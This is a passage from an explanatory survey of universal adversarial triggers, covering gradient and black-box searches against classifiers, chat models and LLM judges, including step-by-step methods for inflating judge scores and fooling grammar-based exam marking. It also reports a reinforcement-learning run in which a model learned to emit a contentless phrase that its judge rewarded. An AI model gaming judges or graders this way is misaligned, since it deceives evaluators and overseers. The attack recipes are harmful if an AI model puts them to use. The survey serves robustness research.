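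Li and colleagues questioned whether the attacker needs class impressions. They used one ordinary text, which an attacker could write by hand, and made ten variants of it at each step. Depending on the version of the attack, they either added a little random noise to the text's embeddings or scaled the embeddings in even steps from near zero to full size. They averaged the gradient over the ten variants and ranked replacement words as usual. They concluded that class impressions speed up the search but are not necessary.

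Results from the single-text search varied widely from model to model. On film reviews, the version with noise and the usual batch search each succeeded on 53% of the texts against a recurrent network, which reads words in order. Across the film-review models, 16 of the 21 trigger words from the single-text search also appeared in triggers from the batch search. On reviews from the website Yelp, the scaling version succeeded on 100% of the texts against a recurrent network, compared with 55% for the batch search. But against a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, both single-text versions scored 0% on the Yelp reviews, while the batch search scored 100%. The batch search succeeded on at least 10% of the texts for every Yelp model tested.

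## How much do gradient-found triggers reduce accuracy on unseen text?

A gradient-found trigger can leave a model's accuracy on unseen text almost unchanged or reduce it to nearly zero, even when the trigger is tested on the same model it was learned on. The drop depends largely on the task, the label under attack, and the length of the trigger. Some of the most striking figures are hard to interpret because the added words may change the right answer.

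### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier that was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. Their three-word trigger lowered its accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, but with diminishing effect. One word lowered it to 46%, a drop of 40 percentage points, while ten words lowered it to 13%, only 16 points below the three-word result.

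Wallace and colleagues also added a single made-up word of four characters to attack a version of the classifier that uses ELMo embeddings. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 51.5% on positive sentences and from 90.1% to 52.2% on negative ones.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, turned out to be no safer. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, ran the same kind of search against DistilBERT, a compact transformer trained to classify reviews. These are their results on test data:

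| Reviews | No trigger | Five tokens | Ten tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Negative | 92.4% | 10% | 1.6% |

These drops are larger than those for the LSTM, but the two experiments may have allowed different words in their triggers. Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words. In their brief description of the experiment, Subhash and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

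That rule matters a great deal, as a test by Arockiaraj and colleagues shows. They found the most frequent words in the negative reviews of the training data, leaving out common ones such as "film", and put the top three in front of positive reviews. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 38.1%. Putting the top three words from positive reviews in front of negative ones cut accuracy from 89.3% to 44.2%. These drops were about two-thirds as large as the gradient search's on positive reviews and a little over half as large on negative ones. A search that may use sentiment words should therefore be compared with this word-counting method, because random words are too easy to beat.

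### One word in front of a sentence pair

For natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the second sentence of each pair. They searched for these words on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, using the averaged gradients of two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The table gives test accuracy for each correct answer, averaged over the five best words found for it.

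| Correct answer | ESIM, no trigger | ESIM, one word | Decomposable Attention, no trigger | Decomposable Attention, one word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows | 89.5% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 3.8% | 79.7% | 16.0% |
| Contradicts | 86.3% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 66.6% |

The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the model gives. When the second sentence followed from the first, adding "nobody" made Decomposable Attention answer "contradicts" for 99.4% of pairs, and adding "championship" made it answer "neither" for 98.4%. With triggers added, the model made far fewer errors on contradictions, and almost all of those errors were answers of "neither". With any of the five words added, it answered "follows" for at most 3% of the contradictions, compared with 5% without a trigger.

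Adding a trigger word may change the correct answer. Suppose the first sentence is "Two men kick a ball across a field" and the second is "Two men are playing outside". With "championship" in front of the second, a careful reader could answer "neither", because the first sentence doesn't mention a championship. "Nobody" could be read as a clumsy negation. By contrast, a sentence that already contradicts another will usually still contradict it after someone adds a stray word. So the answers for which accuracy collapsed are also the ones that an extra word is most likely to change.

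Wallace and colleagues do not report asking people to relabel the altered pairs, so we can't say how much of the drop comes from changes in the correct label. Such changes seem unlikely to explain all of it, since one ungrammatical word would have to change people's labels for nearly every pair. Wallace and colleagues trace much of the effect to regularities in the wording of SNLI.

### Making a model return a chosen answer

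Wallace and colleagues tested triggers on BiDAF, a reading comprehension model. They put a trigger of about ten tokens, containing a false answer, at the start of each paragraph and measured how often BiDAF returned that answer. The false answers were "donald trump" for "who" questions, "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where", and a violent phrase for "why". The questions came from SQuAD, whose test set is hidden from researchers, so the team learned the triggers on 2,000 examples set aside from the training data and tested them on the development set.

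An attack counted as a success only if the model marked exactly the false answer. If the model marked "new york" plus the next word, the attack counted as a failure, even though the user still got a wrong answer. The success rate therefore omits some of the errors a trigger causes, and it can't be subtracted from the model's ordinary accuracy.

A model may give a name or date at the start of a paragraph as its answer even without the words around it. Wallace and colleagues measured this effect by adding the false answer alone.

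| Question type | Questions tested | Correct without attack (exact match) | False answer returned when added alone | False answer returned with full trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why | 155 | 32.3% | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 72.5% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 80.6% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 60.0% | 16.9% | 46.7% |

"Why" questions have the lowest success rate, but the search made a large difference on them. The violent phrase alone succeeded on one question out of 155, and the full trigger succeeded on 49. For "when" questions, the date alone accounted for much of the success rate, and the surrounding words added only 15 points.

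The words surrounding the false answer in a trigger can also work with other answers. Wallace and colleagues replaced each answer with another of the same kind, such as "los angeles" for "new york", without searching again, and the model returned the new answers 41–49% of the time. The trigger's position mattered more. Moving a second set of triggers, learned on two copies of BiDAF, from the start of the paragraph to the end reduced success from 34.4% to 13.5% on "who" questions and from 39.4% to 13.9% on "when" questions, but raised it from 31.6% to 37.4% on "why" questions.

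Accuracy doesn't apply to the text GPT-2 generates, so Wallace and colleagues labelled 100 outputs by hand. They judged 63 of them explicitly racist, compared with 2 when they gave the model only the one ordinary word in the trigger. These outputs came from the trigger alone, with no user's text after it. The count therefore shows that the trigger is powerful, but not how often it works on unseen inputs, for which they give only examples.

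### Unfair clauses in contracts

A company could use a trigger to get an unfair clause past screening software. Xu and colleagues attacked a detector of such clauses built on LEGAL-BERT, a transformer trained on legal text. Of the 100 contracts in their data, they used 40 to train the model, 40 to search for triggers and 20 for testing, so every test clause came from a contract that was not used in the search. This is a stricter test than splitting clauses at random, since clauses from one contract tend to resemble each other.

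Without a trigger, they give the model's accuracy on unfair clauses as 80.1%. With one, it fell to these levels:

| Trigger length | At the beginning | In the middle | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three tokens | 56.7% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| Five tokens | 31.4% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| Eight tokens | 12.8% | 16.9% | 19.2% |

Trigger length mattered more than position here. The best eight-token trigger without word fragments or special markers still lowered accuracy to 13.9%. For comparison, Xu and colleagues inserted the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data, which lowered accuracy only to about 60%.

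The starting accuracy of 80.1% on unfair clauses is slightly doubtful because Xu and colleagues give the same figure as the model's F1 score for those clauses. F1 combines the share of unfair clauses that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The two numbers match only if the model misses as many unfair clauses as it wrongly flags fair ones, so the true starting accuracy may be somewhat higher or lower. This makes the size of the three-token drop less certain but hardly affects the eight-token drop.

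The triggers for unfair clauses are also unlikely to change the correct label, because they consist largely of courtroom vocabulary, such as "witness should testify", which doesn't make a clause fairer. This is less certain for the triggers used on fair clauses. An eight-token trigger cut accuracy on fair clauses from 97.7% to 9.0%, and a three-token one cut it to 69.8%. But the three-token trigger was "not liable whenever", and adding those words may well make a fair clause unfair.

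### Small language models

One of the models that Soor and colleagues attacked by mixing tokens was Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They learned each suffix on the training data of their five tasks and tested it on the validation data. The prompts in the table are zero-shot, meaning they contain no worked examples. The last column gives Soor and colleagues' results for the older baseline named after Wallace and colleagues.

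| Task | Accuracy without suffix | Change, 4 tokens | Change, 6 tokens | Change, 10 tokens | Older method, 4 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91% | −17.2 | −16.4 | −11.7 | 0 |
| RTE (inference) | 83% | −5.5 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1 |
| MRPC (paraphrase detection) | 77% | −28.1 | −14.8 | −24.2 | −3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 74% | −16.4 | −12.5 | −10.9 | −2 |
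| PIQA (everyday physics) | 64% | −6.3 | −5.5 | −4.7 | −2 |

The changes are in percentage points. Soor and colleagues also report a measure of the model's confidence, but they say in one place that a rise in it indicates a stronger attack and in another that a fall does, so accuracy is the more reliable measure.

Unlike in the earlier studies, longer suffixes did not do better, and the four-token suffix reduced accuracy the most on every task. There is little reason to expect the best possible ten-token suffix to be weaker than the best four-token one, so a good one was probably harder to find among so many more combinations.

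Chance may also account for some of these differences. In Soor and colleagues' table of results for these suffixes, every zero-shot change matches a multiple of 1/128 to the three decimals given, which suggests that they tested each suffix on only 128 examples per task. If so, the three drops on RTE amount to seven, one and two examples, and the difference between four and six tokens on SST-2 is a single review. The drops of 17 points on SST-2 and 28 on MRPC are too large to attribute to chance.

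Soor and colleagues repeated the test with four worked examples in each prompt. They write that the examples weaken the attack, but in their figures for Qwen2-1.5B the four-token suffix does more damage with the examples than without them on all five tasks, including a drop of 37 points on MRPC. The accuracy changes for SST-2 and BoolQ in this test are also identical at all three lengths, which looks like a copying error. I would put little weight on these figures until someone reruns the test.

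The near-zero results for the older method are no more reliable. With four worked examples in the prompt, that method lowered accuracy on MRPC by 41 points, more than the new suffix did. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) also compares a new attack with a four-token trigger in the style of Wallace and colleagues, on the same model and the same five tasks. The trigger lowered zero-shot accuracy in that comparison by 7 points on SST-2, 8 on BoolQ, 15 on RTE, 16 on PIQA and 21 on MRPC. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The older method may be weaker on this model, but how much weaker seems to depend on who implements it.

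### Larger models

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test on larger models, in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*. They tested four open-weight chat models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on nine benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. For each attack, they added a fixed piece of text to every question and recorded the change in the benchmark's own score.

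A trigger found with Wallace and colleagues' method and placed before the question raised scores by 0.4 points on average. A suffix from GCG, a newer gradient-guided search, lowered them by 24.3 points. That drop ranged from 12 points on a set of competition mathematics problems to 38 on school science questions. Handwritten distractions, such as instructions about length or format, lowered scores by 12.1 points, even though Wu and colleagues picked the most harmful one for each model and benchmark.

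GCG's damage to benchmark scores is surprisingly large for a side effect. Wu and colleagues ran each existing method with its original objective, and GCG's is to get past chat models' refusals. A gradient search aimed directly at wrong answers might lower accuracy further, but this experiment did not include one. The older method also kept its original objective, so its harmless result is weak evidence of what it could do with a suitable one.

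Wu and colleagues' own suffixes, which they found without computing gradients through the target model, lowered scores by 40.2 points on average. Here too, longer suffixes did not always lower scores more. Across the four models, 16-token suffixes lowered scores by 20.9 points, about half as much as 32-token suffixes did. But on the Qwen model, the only one they tested at 64 tokens, the 64-token suffix lowered the score by 26.1 points, compared with 66.5 for the 32-token suffix.

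Neither Soor and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested the far larger open-weight models now available. Outsiders can't run a gradient search on closed commercial models, so Liu and colleagues attacked Jev with black-box access.

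## How can a universal phrase be found without gradients?

An attacker without gradients can change the input, run the model, and keep the change if it moves the output toward the attacker's goal. The simplest way to build a phrase like this is greedy search, in which the attacker picks the best first word, then the best word to follow it, and so on, without revising earlier choices. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used greedy search in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* to attack LLM judges, large language models that score or compare texts. Developers use these judges to rank chatbots, and some examiners use them to mark written work.

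### One word at a time

The search runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty phrase.
2. Take each word in the vocabulary in turn, put it after the phrase so far, and add the result to the end of every text in the attack training set.
3. Ask the judge to score all these texts, and average the scores.
4. Keep the word with the highest average, and return to step 2 until the phrase is long enough.

If d is the phrase so far, V the vocabulary and s(x) the judge's score for a text x, the next word is

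$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \in V}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(x_i \oplus d \oplus w).$$

The number of model calls in one pass of greedy search is the number of positions times the number of words in the vocabulary times the number of texts. For a four-word phrase, a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 40 texts, that is 4 × 20,000 × 40 = 3.2 million calls. Testing every possible four-word phrase on the same texts would take about 6 × 10¹⁸. If gradients are used to shortlist 20 words per position, as Wallace and colleagues did for film reviews, one pass takes only 3,200 calls plus the gradient computation.

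The saving has a price, because greedy search can miss words that work only together. Suppose the vocabulary has three words and the judge's average score is 3.0 without a phrase. These invented figures give the average score for each phrase of one or two words:

| First word | Alone | Followed by A | Followed by B | Followed by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
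| C | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Greedy search picks A, then tests the three phrases that begin with A and chooses "A B", which scores 3.6. It never tests "B C", which would score 4.6. A beam search that kept the two best first words, A and B, would find "B C". But if B alone had scored 2.8, the beam would have kept A and C and also missed "B C".

### Raising the scores of an LLM judge

Raina and colleagues used two collections of machine-written text. One has 100 passages with 16 summaries each, and the other has 60 dialogues with six possible responses each. They learned the phrase on 20% of the passages and dialogues and tested it on the other 80%. For learning, they used only two summaries per passage and two responses per dialogue, a total of 40 summaries and 24 responses.

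They attacked FlanT5-xl as a surrogate for larger judges. It is an open model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run millions of times. They asked it for a score from 1 to 5, read off the probability of each score, and took the weighted average. The average helps the search because it rises when a word moves a little probability from 3 to 4, even though the most probable score stays the same.

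They learned a separate phrase for each quality the judge assessed. The table gives the results of four-word phrases on the test texts. The last column shows the average probability that the judge, comparing two texts, prefers the one with the phrase. Without a phrase, that probability is 50%.

| Quality assessed | Score without phrase | Score with phrase | Preferred in comparisons, with phrase |
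| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 | 4.74 | 51.34% |
| Summaries, consistency with the source | 3.88 | 4.35 | 57.10% |
| Dialogue responses, overall | 2.93 | 4.63 | 53.94% |
| Dialogue responses, continuity | 3.02 | 4.32 | 54.06% |

The phrases for scoring are mostly ungrammatical strings of rare words of praise. A human marker would hardly raise a summary's mark for having such words added to the end, so the rise is an error. The effect was also similar across all 16 summarising systems, whose average scores with the phrase attached were between 4.62 and 4.77, although the search had used summaries from only two of them.

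Raina and colleagues also report how an attacked summary ranks among the unaltered summaries of the same passage. Without an attack, the average rank among 16 summaries is 8.5. The four-word phrase brought it to 1.03, so nearly every attacked summary came first. Rank makes the attack look a bit more decisive than it is, because FlanT5-xl was a poor judge of summaries even without the attack. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, and its averages for the 16 systems lay between 3.61 and 3.79. When scores are that close, a small rise can put a summary first. The attack's effect on the score itself, a rise of a full point on a five-point scale, doesn't depend on how close the other scores are.

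### Why comparison is harder to attack

Raina and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of texts twice, once in each order, and averaged the two probabilities. In these comparisons, the four-word phrase for summaries changed the average rank only slightly, from 8.50 to 7.96.

The average probability of being preferred was 52.8% with one word, 46.5% with two, 54.5% with three and 51.3% with four, so a more careful attacker would have stopped at three. With two words, the summaries were less likely to be preferred than with no phrase at all. Raina and colleagues' greedy search has to append a word in every round, even if no available word helps, and a gain on a few dozen summaries may not carry over to new ones. Testing each length on a further set of texts would reveal both problems.

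Their explanation is that a judge giving a score sees only the attacked text, so the attacker needs to find just one kind of odd input that the model wrongly rates as excellent. In a comparison, the judge also sees an unaltered text, and the phrase must make the attacked text win whatever that other text is.

Raina and colleagues also tested a second explanation for the robustness of comparison. The judge sees both orders, so the phrase has to push it towards "the first text" in one and "the second text" in the other. If this conflict protected comparison, a phrase should do far better when the attacked text always comes first, but it did only slightly better. A phrase learned for that setting reached an average rank of 6.17 with one word and 6.81 with three, and one learned for the second position reached 7.06 with four. These ranks are far from the 1.03 for scoring, and they conclude that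 something else must account for most of the robustness.

The phrase may affect FlanT5-xl's comparisons less than its scores partly because the model judges better when it compares, but that can't be the only reason. For summaries overall, its comparisons had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, more than twice that of its scores. But on the continuity of dialogue responses, both methods had a correlation of about 0.43, and the phrase still raised the score by 1.3 points while moving comparisons by only four percentage points.

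Gradients did not improve the greedy phrases. Raina and colleagues started GCG, the gradient-guided search that Wu and colleagues later tested on larger models, from those phrases. In the scoring tests, the average rank worsened from 1.03 to 2.42 for summaries and from 1.07 to 3.56 for dialogue responses. The middle rank among six responses per dialogue is 3.5, so the dialogue phrase had lost its effect. In the comparison tests, the ranks barely changed.

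This result is weak evidence against using gradients in general. A search that starts with a good phrase and accepts only changes that improve the average score can't finish with a worse average on its own attack training set. GCG either optimised a slightly different objective, accepted swaps that worsened the average score, or made gains that did not carry over to new texts. Raina and colleagues ran it with its default settings and do not say which of these happened.

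Comparison is not safer against every kind of manipulation either. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and had another model rewrite the one the judge had rated lower to be more assertive, long-winded or flattering. The four open judges tested then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, but the order changed in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

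These rewrites differ from text to text, so they are not universal attacks, and some may have improved the answers. But the result still casts doubt on a simple rule that comparison is robust. The two studies may differ because an unaltered text beside the attacked one makes gibberish easier to spot, while a forced choice between two similar answers magnifies a difference in style. In a separate test on answers of equal quality, Tripathi and colleagues found that judges gave tied scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

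An attacker can also stop the comparison from taking place. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one constant response to every question in a benchmark where GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's. Responses consisting only of self-praise or pleas for a win succeeded less than 1% of the time. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions won 76.8% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It succeeded because the judge mistook the fake text for the texts it was supposed to compare.

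Zheng and colleagues then raised the figure to 86.5% by random search. They added a prefix to the response, changed it at random, and kept the version with the lowest loss averaged over ten instructions from a different, public collection. The 384 steps took several thousand queries, about a thousandth of what the greedy search above required. An optimised string without the counterfeit layout was ineffective, as expected from Raina and colleagues' explanation, since such a string leaves the judge with a real comparison to make.

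### Evolving a phrase

Random search keeps one phrase and changes it. Evolutionary search keeps a whole set of phrases, changes them all, and can combine parts of one with parts of another. Liu and colleagues used it against Jev, the commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability for each option. Their attack starts from documents for which Jev correctly answers "yes" and looks for a suffix that raises the probability of "no":

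1. Start from a short seed text.
2. Make 64 new suffixes, called children, out of the best ones so far. Suffixes with a higher rank have a better chance of becoming parents.
3. Give each child one to three random edits. An edit may replace, insert, delete, swap or copy words, add a random string of characters, or splice in part of another suffix.
4. Append every child to ten training documents, query Jev once for each document, and average the ten probabilities of "no".
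5. Rank the children together with the old suffixes, and keep the best 16, called elites.
6. Return to step 2. After every ten generations without progress, add one more edit per child, so that the search looks further afield.

The ranking puts suffixes whose average exceeds 50% first. After that it goes by the average minus a small penalty for length.

Jev's probabilities vary slightly when the same request is repeated. On attacked emails, the standard deviation between repeats was 0.03–0.04. Averaging over ten documents should cut that to about 0.01, but a few of the 64 children in each generation will still score too high by chance. So when a suffix first passes 50%, the program tests it three more times and accepts it only if it passes at least twice. It then tries deleting words from right to left, keeps the deletions that leave the suffix working, and confirms the shortened suffix in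 the same way.

The words come from a list of about 110 entries, mostly punctuation and words such as "question", "answer" and "topic". Liu and colleagues banned words that name the question's subject from this list, which works for topics but not for opinions. A suffix found for film reviews flipped the predicted sentiment of 13 of 30 unseen reviews, but they left that result out of their totals because added words can change a review's actual sentiment.

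With only 110 words to choose from, greedy search would also need few queries. A 12-word suffix tested on ten documents would take 12 × 110 × 10 = 13,200 queries, compared with up to 50,000 for the evolutionary search. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 40 texts, even a four-word phrase would take about two days at the 65,000 queries an hour that Liu and colleagues got from Jev. They did not try greedy search, so they did not test how much the evolutionary search gains from being able to revise earlier words.

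The full evolutionary search was compared with two simpler methods on three emails, each attacked separately, with 1,500 queries per search. Random changes to the seed text, made without using Jev's answers, never raised the probability of "no" above 7%. Changing a single suffix step by step flipped the answer on one email and raised the probability to about 25% on the other two. The full evolutionary search also flipped one email and reached 48% on the other two. These results show that the search needs feedback, but three emails are too few to settle much else.

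### One suffix for all documents against one for each

Success rates differed widely between kinds of text. Overall, they were 43% for the nine shared suffixes (114 of 264 held-out documents) and 32% for separate searches (58 of 180). The seed text alone flipped none of the held-out documents, so the search produced the whole effect.

| Kind of text | Average length in tokens | Flipped by separate searches | Flipped by the shared suffix |
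| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 15 | 65% | 57% |
| News items | 50 | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 66 | 5% | 63% |
| Posts from a question-and-answer site | 86 | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 109 | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 261 | 40% | 10% |
| Newsgroup posts | 283 | 55% | 42% |
| Court decisions | 2,163 | 15% | 57% |
| Full scientific papers | 2,831 | 5% | 50% |

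The shared suffix did better on only four of the nine collections, though by large margins. The universal search failed on news items and paper abstracts. It tried all 5,000 candidates in its budget without bringing the average on the ten training documents above 50%, and its best suffix flipped 10% of unseen documents. On the other seven collections, the shared suffixes flipped 108 of 204 documents, or 53%.

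A rate of about half is to be expected, because the search stops as soon as the average probability of "no" on the ten training documents passes 50% and stays above 50% in the repeat queries. When Liu and colleagues ran new queries on the held-out documents, the average probability of "no" for these seven collections was between 44% and 55%. The suffixes therefore did almost as well on new documents as on the training documents, and a search that continued past 50% might well flip more.

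A universal suffix can beat one made for a single document partly because, as noted earlier, one universal search could use as many queries as 25 separate ones. But an attacker with 20 documents, the number per collection in this experiment, has to run 20 separate searches. In total, the separate searches cost about $25 and the universal ones about $27. For nearly the same money, the attacker gets either 58 flipped documents or nine suffixes that work on any number of further documents at no extra cost.

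Most of the separate searches' successes came after the first 1,000 queries, so allowing more queries would help them. Nobody has run them with 5,000 candidates each or started them from the shared suffix. Those experiments would show whether being universal itself gives a suffix any advantage.

Another reason may be that Jev's interface rounds probabilities to the nearest hundredth. If a document starts with a 1% probability of "no", a slightly better suffix may leave the reported figure at 1%, so the search can't detect the improvement. With ten documents, the model is likely to be less certain about a few, and their probabilities will change first. Averaging across documents also reduces the noise. This explanation would fit the poor results of separate searches on court decisions and full papers, but not their success on newsgroup posts. Liu and colleagues did not test it.

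The two success rates also come from different tests. A separate search counted as successful once its suffix passed the repeat queries, while a shared suffix had to flip a document in most of ten fresh queries. Under roughly the stricter standard, 50 of the 58 successful separate searches still succeeded, which lowers their rate from 32% to 28%. When the shared suffixes were queried again, their flips rose from 114 to 122. The comparison uses only 20 documents per collection for one method and at most 30 for the other, so differences for a single kind of text are uncertain unless they are large.

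### Answers of a few characters

Researchers have found some universal phrases by accident. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found theirs when a training run went wrong. They were training a model to answer questions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. An LLM judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave a reward if the two answers matched. Instead of answering, the model wrote only the same two-word opening phrase on 94% of new questions, and the judge approved about 90% of its outputs. The training had in effect searched for a universal answer using only the judge's verdicts.

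Zhao and colleagues then tested ten fixed responses on judges of the same kind. One was a blank space, three were single punctuation marks, and six were words or stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. Each replaced the whole answer, so every approval was a mistake. The questions came from five collections, which included school arithmetic, competition mathematics and general knowledge.

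| Judge | Wrongly approved, average over all ten responses | Highest rate for one response on one collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The average is roughly what an attacker would get by picking one of the ten responses without testing it. An attacker who could try all ten on the judge first would get a result closer to the last column.

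The commercial judges did much better than the large open ones but still did poorly on some test sets. Claude 4 Sonnet approved 0.7% of the empty answers on one general collection but 28.2% on competition mathematics. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern in mathematics, approving 3.6% on the competition problems and 21.5% on school arithmetic.

Larger judges were not safer. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest had the lowest error rate, but it was nearly useless as a judge because its verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's little more than chance would predict. The error rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response they are supposed to judge. They occasionally saw Claude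 4 do this.

If that is right, hiding the question should help, because the judge then has nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, hiding the question lowered the average rate of wrong approvals from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics problems. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation fits the mathematics results better than the open-ended ones. A judge of open-ended answers also often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

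Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. For Qwen2.5-72B, the approval rate on one general collection fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. On school arithmetic it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%, and for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.8% to 87.6%. Retraining was more reliable. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled these sentences as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge approved the ten responses 0.1% of the time, although none of them was in the training data.

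An attacker who knows one such response can find others without querying the judge. Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words, and used sentence embeddings to find those closest in meaning to three of the ten responses. They tried six of these on GPT-4o. The average rate of wrong approvals ranged from 5.4% on competition mathematics to 26.3% on school arithmetic, about as high as for the original ten.

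Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search and ran it on newer open judges, including Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3. They used the judge itself to generate the strings. Given a question and a cue that a solution follows, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a beam search collects its most probable continuations of one to seven tokens. They then put each continuation in the answer slot and checked whether the verdict changed to "yes". They did this for 50 questions and ranked the strings by how many verdicts each one flipped. The strings read as ordinary text because the search collects only continuations to which the model assigns a high probability.

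For 22 of 24 combinations of a judge and a question set, the strings together flipped more than 90% of the verdicts that should have been "no". This figure counts a verdict as flipped if any string in the pool flips it, and one pool held 936 strings, so it overstates how universal any one string is. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%, but some did far better. One everyday word followed by a comma made a judge from the Qwen3 family accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

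In these tests too, the string replaced the whole answer. Li and colleagues also appended the strings to a wrong solution, which is closer to what Raina's phrases and the Jev suffixes do. The average rate then fell to 27.5% for a small Llama model and to at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. Unlike an empty solution, a wrong one gives the judge a final answer to check against the reference.

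## How is a fixed word mapping learned, and how well does it work?

Grammar-correction software can help to mark a language exam. It rewrites each of the candidate's sentences, and a program counts the corrections. Fewer corrections mean a better mark, and none counts as perfect fluency. A candidate who wants to cheat can't query the software before the exam, so they need a ready-made way to make it miss mistakes. The method must also be easy to apply, since the candidate is still learning English. Raina and Gales used their substitution dictionary to attack Gramformer, a public transformer model that they had trained further on corrected English essays.

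### Learning the dictionary

The attack training set was the training portion of FCE, a collection of about 34,000 sentences from learners' exam scripts. The search runs as follows:

1. Keep the sentences that contain a grammatical mistake, sort their words by part of speech, and take the most frequent words in each class as targets.
2. Replace a target, such as the noun "life", with another word of the same class wherever it occurs.
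3. Run Gramformer on the altered sentences and count its corrections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every word in the class, enter the one with the fewest corrections in the dictionary, and go on to the next target.

If S(x) is the number of corrections to a sentence x, and C(t) is the set of words in the same class as the target t, the dictionary entry for t is

$$w^*(t) = \arg\min_{w \in C(t)}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} S\big(x_j[t \to w]\big),$$

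where x[t → w] is the sentence with t replaced by w. The target itself belongs to C(t), so the search can also leave a word alone. It did so for "last", "much", "so" and "only", and for all three conjunctions tested. A replacement that beats the original word in training but increases corrections on other texts has therefore failed at input transfer.

This search takes a lot of computation for nouns. The word list held 25,955 common nouns, and "time" occurs 1,137 times in the faulty training sentences, so trying every noun in each of those places takes about 30 million runs of the model. The seven nouns for which Raina and Gales report results occur 5,413 times in total, so searching for replacements for all of them takes about 140 million runs, or 16 days at a hundred sentences a second. The adjective "good" needs only 1.8 million runs, because it has 788 occurrences and 2,300 possible replacements.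 Even if the program skips sentences without the target word, as these estimates assume, the search is long enough to show why Raina and Gales limited the number of targets.

### What a dictionary does to a sentence

The learned entries include good → cavernous, many → dubious, time → panama, money → topsoil and school → trifecta. Suppose a candidate wants to write:

> I had good time at school but I spent many money.

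With those five entries, the sentence becomes:

> I had cavernous panama at trifecta but I spent dubious topsoil.

The original has two mistakes, a missing "a" before "good time" and "many" with an uncountable noun. The new version still lacks the "a", but replacing "many" with "dubious" removes the second mistake, because "dubious" can go with an uncountable noun. Replacing "school" with "trifecta" adds a new mistake, because "at trifecta" needs an article, unlike "at school".

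A fall in the number of corrections can mean that the software missed a mistake or that the replacement removed it. Raina and Gales report only the number of corrections, so their results do not show which happened. In either case, the sentence loses its meaning and no human examiner would accept it, so the attack makes sense only where software does the marking without a human.

### Corrections on other texts

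Raina and Gales first tried the replacements on the FCE test set, which has 2,734 sentences. The table shows some of the results, calculated only on sentences that contain the target word. When they tested a word, they kept the replacements they had already made in the same class.

| Replacement | Sentences | Corrections per sentence before | Corrections per sentence after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
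| time → panama | 107 | 2.159 | 1.972 |
| life → metamorphosis | 85 | 1.953 | 1.824 |
| school → trifecta | 15 | 1.867 | 1.200 |
| many → dubious | 57 | 2.122 | 1.897 |
| other → extraterrestrial | 60 | 2.100 | 2.300 |
| very → stylistically | 181 | 2.061 | 2.122 |
| just → passionately | 69 | 1.783 | 1.797 |

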